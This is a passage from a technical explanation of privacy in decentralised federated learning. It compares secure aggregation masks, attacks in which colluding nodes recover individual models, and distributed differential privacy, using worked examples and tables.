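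A receiver that colludes with some of its neighbours can subtract their models from the sum. On the four-node ring, B and C together can subtract C's 3 from the total of 9 and recover A's 6. CESAR lets a network require at least s masks on every parameter, so that a receiver must collude with at least s of its other neighbours to isolate a model. Biswas and colleagues simulated networks of 100 nodes with 25 neighbours each, with 15 of the nodes colluding. With s = 9, the chance that any honest node was at risk was 1.45%. With s of 13 or more, no honest node was at risk in any of 250,000 simulated networks. But a receiver with d neighbours can require at most d − 1 masks, so sparse networks can't use values of s that high.

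Colluders who can't isolate a model may still learn the sum of a few models. Biswas and colleagues measured how much such sums reveal in a network of 32 nodes with five neighbours each and very uneven CIFAR-10 data. They ran a membership attack on one node's model, then on its average with one other model, and so on up to the average of all the neighbours' models. When nodes sent all their parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.24 lower for the full average than for the single model. Adding one other model already lowered the AUC a lot.

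Ji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with information theory. For independent, normally distributed gradients with equal weights, the calculation is short. The sum of d neighbours' values has d times the variance of one value, of which d − 1 parts remain uncertain to someone who already knows the victim's value. The sum therefore reveals

½ · log₂(d / (d − 1))

bits about each coordinate of a neighbour's gradient. (The printed formula also contains a factor of 2πe, which should cancel.) This is 0.5 bits with two neighbours, 0.16 with five and 0.02 with 35. Added up over all the neighbours, the leak falls only from 1 bit to 0.8 and 0.73, so a denser network mainly spreads a similar loss over more people.

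Secure aggregation therefore reverses the effect of density, so denser networks leak less on average, and a complete network reveals no more than a participant in ordinary federated learning would see. Ji and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 50 nodes. They write in one sentence of their discussion of the image attacks that sparser networks are safer under secure aggregation, but this contradicts their theorem and simulations.

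### Combining several sums

The formula covers one sum, but an attacker may see several. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attacker who controls two nodes with the same neighbours, except that only one is linked to the victim. If that node receives 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 and the other receives 4 + 7 = 11, subtracting gives the victim's value, 9. The attack doesn't require a weakness in the cryptography. In a complete network, where both nodes are linked to the victim, the second can get the smaller sum by pretending that the victim has dropped out. CESAR assumes that all participants follow the protocol and have verified identities. Verified identities make it harder for an attacker to add a second node, but they don't stop two real participants from colluding.

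Colluders can also recover individual values from less obvious combinations of sums. Dekker, Erkin and Conti, in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, treat each secure sum as a black box that reveals only the total and who contributed. Suppose three users hold the values 4, 7 and 9, and three colluders each receive the sum of a different pair: 11, 13 and 16. These sums add up to 40, which counts each value twice, so the three values total 20. Subtracting each sum from 20 gives 9, 7 and 4.

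Dekker and colleagues generated random patterns of links between colluders and their neighbours. Three colluders with 15 neighbours between them could recover at least one neighbour's value in 11.0% of cases, assuming that the values stayed the same. For those cases, the researchers then let the values change while nodes woke up at random times, and the colluders needed an average of 8.8 rounds each. Synchronous training would be easier to attack, since every node uses the same model for all its neighbours in a round, and colluders in the right positions could solve the equations every time.

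This attack can work only if the network contains a short enough cycle, meaning a route along links that returns to its starting point. To isolate one value, the colluders must cancel all the others, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two of their sums. This creates a route from one colluder to a shared neighbour, on to another colluder, and eventually back to the start, with at most 2k links for k colluders. Dekker and colleagues therefore prove that k colluders can't recover any value exactly if the network's shortest cycle is longer than 2k links or if it has no cycles.

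The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The four-node ring is a cycle of length four, yet B and D can't separate A's value from C's because both receive the same sum.

It is also hard to combine with fast training. Dekker and colleagues removed links from random networks of 50 nodes to lengthen the shortest cycle, and averaging then took many more rounds. Well-connected networks always contain short cycles. If 1,000 nodes have six neighbours each, a standard result in graph theory implies a cycle of at most nine links, so this proof can cover at most four colluders.

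Changing the links during training can weaken secure aggregation, although it helps when nodes use noise. A curious node that adds up the values from a new set of neighbours learns as much as an additional colluder would, so over time even a single node may be able to recover individual values.

The proof assumes that attackers know nothing about the data beforehand. A colluder who already knows one neighbour's value can subtract it from a sum, which may expose another neighbour's. DP's guarantee does not depend on what attackers already know.

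### The final model

Since the masks cancel, training produces the same model with secure aggregation as without it, apart from rounding. Secure aggregation therefore neither reduces nor bounds the success of membership and attribute inference against that model.

Hiding who contributed what can still protect participants considerably. In the keyboard example, the server learns that at least one person typed a certain word but not who. The protection is weaker when only one participant could have made a particular contribution. If only one hospital in a consortium treats a rare disease, anyone who finds signs of the disease in the sum knows they came from that hospital.

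### Adding less noise behind the masks

Distributed DP combines the two methods by having nodes add noise to their models and then mask them. Under local DP, every node adds enough noise to hide one contribution, with standard deviation σ. If the observer sees only a sum of m messages, each node can instead add noise with variance σ²/m, like the independent noise in GOPA.

If q of the m contributors collude, drop out or leave out their noise, only (m − q)/m of the planned variance protects the rest. For example, if one of six contributors fails to add its noise, the μ for the others rises by about 10%. To be safe, each node should add noise with variance σ²/(m − q).

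Pasquini and colleagues argue that distributed DP matches the accuracy of federated learning only in a complete network, where it no longer requires less communication. To test this, suppose 100 nodes need σ = 10 in each round, as in the earlier calibration example, and every node has d neighbours. A receiver can subtract its own noise, so m = d.

| Method | Noise at each node | Noise in the network's mean | Factor by which μ rises if colluders isolate a message |
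|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Distributed DP, 2 neighbours | 7.1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Distributed DP, 6 neighbours | 4.1 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Distributed DP, 25 neighbours | 2.0 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Distributed DP, 99 neighbours | 1.0 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Trusted aggregator | – | 0.10 | – |

As Pasquini and colleagues claim, only the complete network matches the trusted aggregator, but distributed DP helps even in sparse networks. With six neighbours, the network's mean contains less than half as much noise as under local DP. Local DP would need six times as many nodes to achieve the same reduction.

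The last column gives a reason for caution in dense networks. Each node there adds less noise of its own, so it has less protection if colluders isolate its message.

The table covers a single sum. In a sparse network, parts of the same gradient return to the observer in later sums, mixed with different noise. Proper calibration would have to treat the whole run as one message, as Bellet and colleagues do, and would probably require more noise than the table shows. The experiments with CESAR and DecentralizePy added no privacy noise, so they don't measure how large the benefit is in practice.

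A sparse network can also sum over more than direct neighbours. Gupta and colleagues' masks need only a connected network, and their masked messages can be public. Nodes could therefore pass these messages along a tree, adding them up on the way, until the total covers all 100 nodes. Each node would then need only a hundredth of the noise variance, even with few links. But every training step would have to wait for the sum to cross the network, and one broken link could stop it. DECOR avoids this wait because it doesn't compute a separate sum over the whole network in each round.

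The choice between noise and masking therefore depends mainly on whether the privacy risk comes from the individual messages or the finished model. The table compares independent noise, masking of sums over d neighbours, and the two combined.

| | Noise alone (local DP) | Masking alone | Masking and noise (distributed DP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | One record or one node's data, within the privacy budget | Each node's model, but not the sum | Each node's model, and one record's or node's effect on the sum, within the budget |
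| From whom | Anyone, even with every message | Receivers and eavesdroppers with limited computing power | The same observers, plus anyone who sees only the sum |
| Accuracy | Large loss under strict budgets | Within 0.5 points for CESAR on CIFAR-10; 3 points lost there with floating-point masks | Between local and central DP; about 1/d of the local noise variance |
| Extra traffic | None | About 3% for full models, 7–35% for sparse ones | About the same as masking alone |
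| Dropouts | No effect on the other nodes' privacy | Nodes must rebuild masks or discard parameters | As for masking alone, and the missing noise weakens privacy |
| Collusion | No effect on the guarantee | Can expose a model completely | Can leave a model with only about 1/d of the noise variance |
| Leakage from the final model | Limited by the budget | Not limited | Limited by the budget if enough contributors add their noise |
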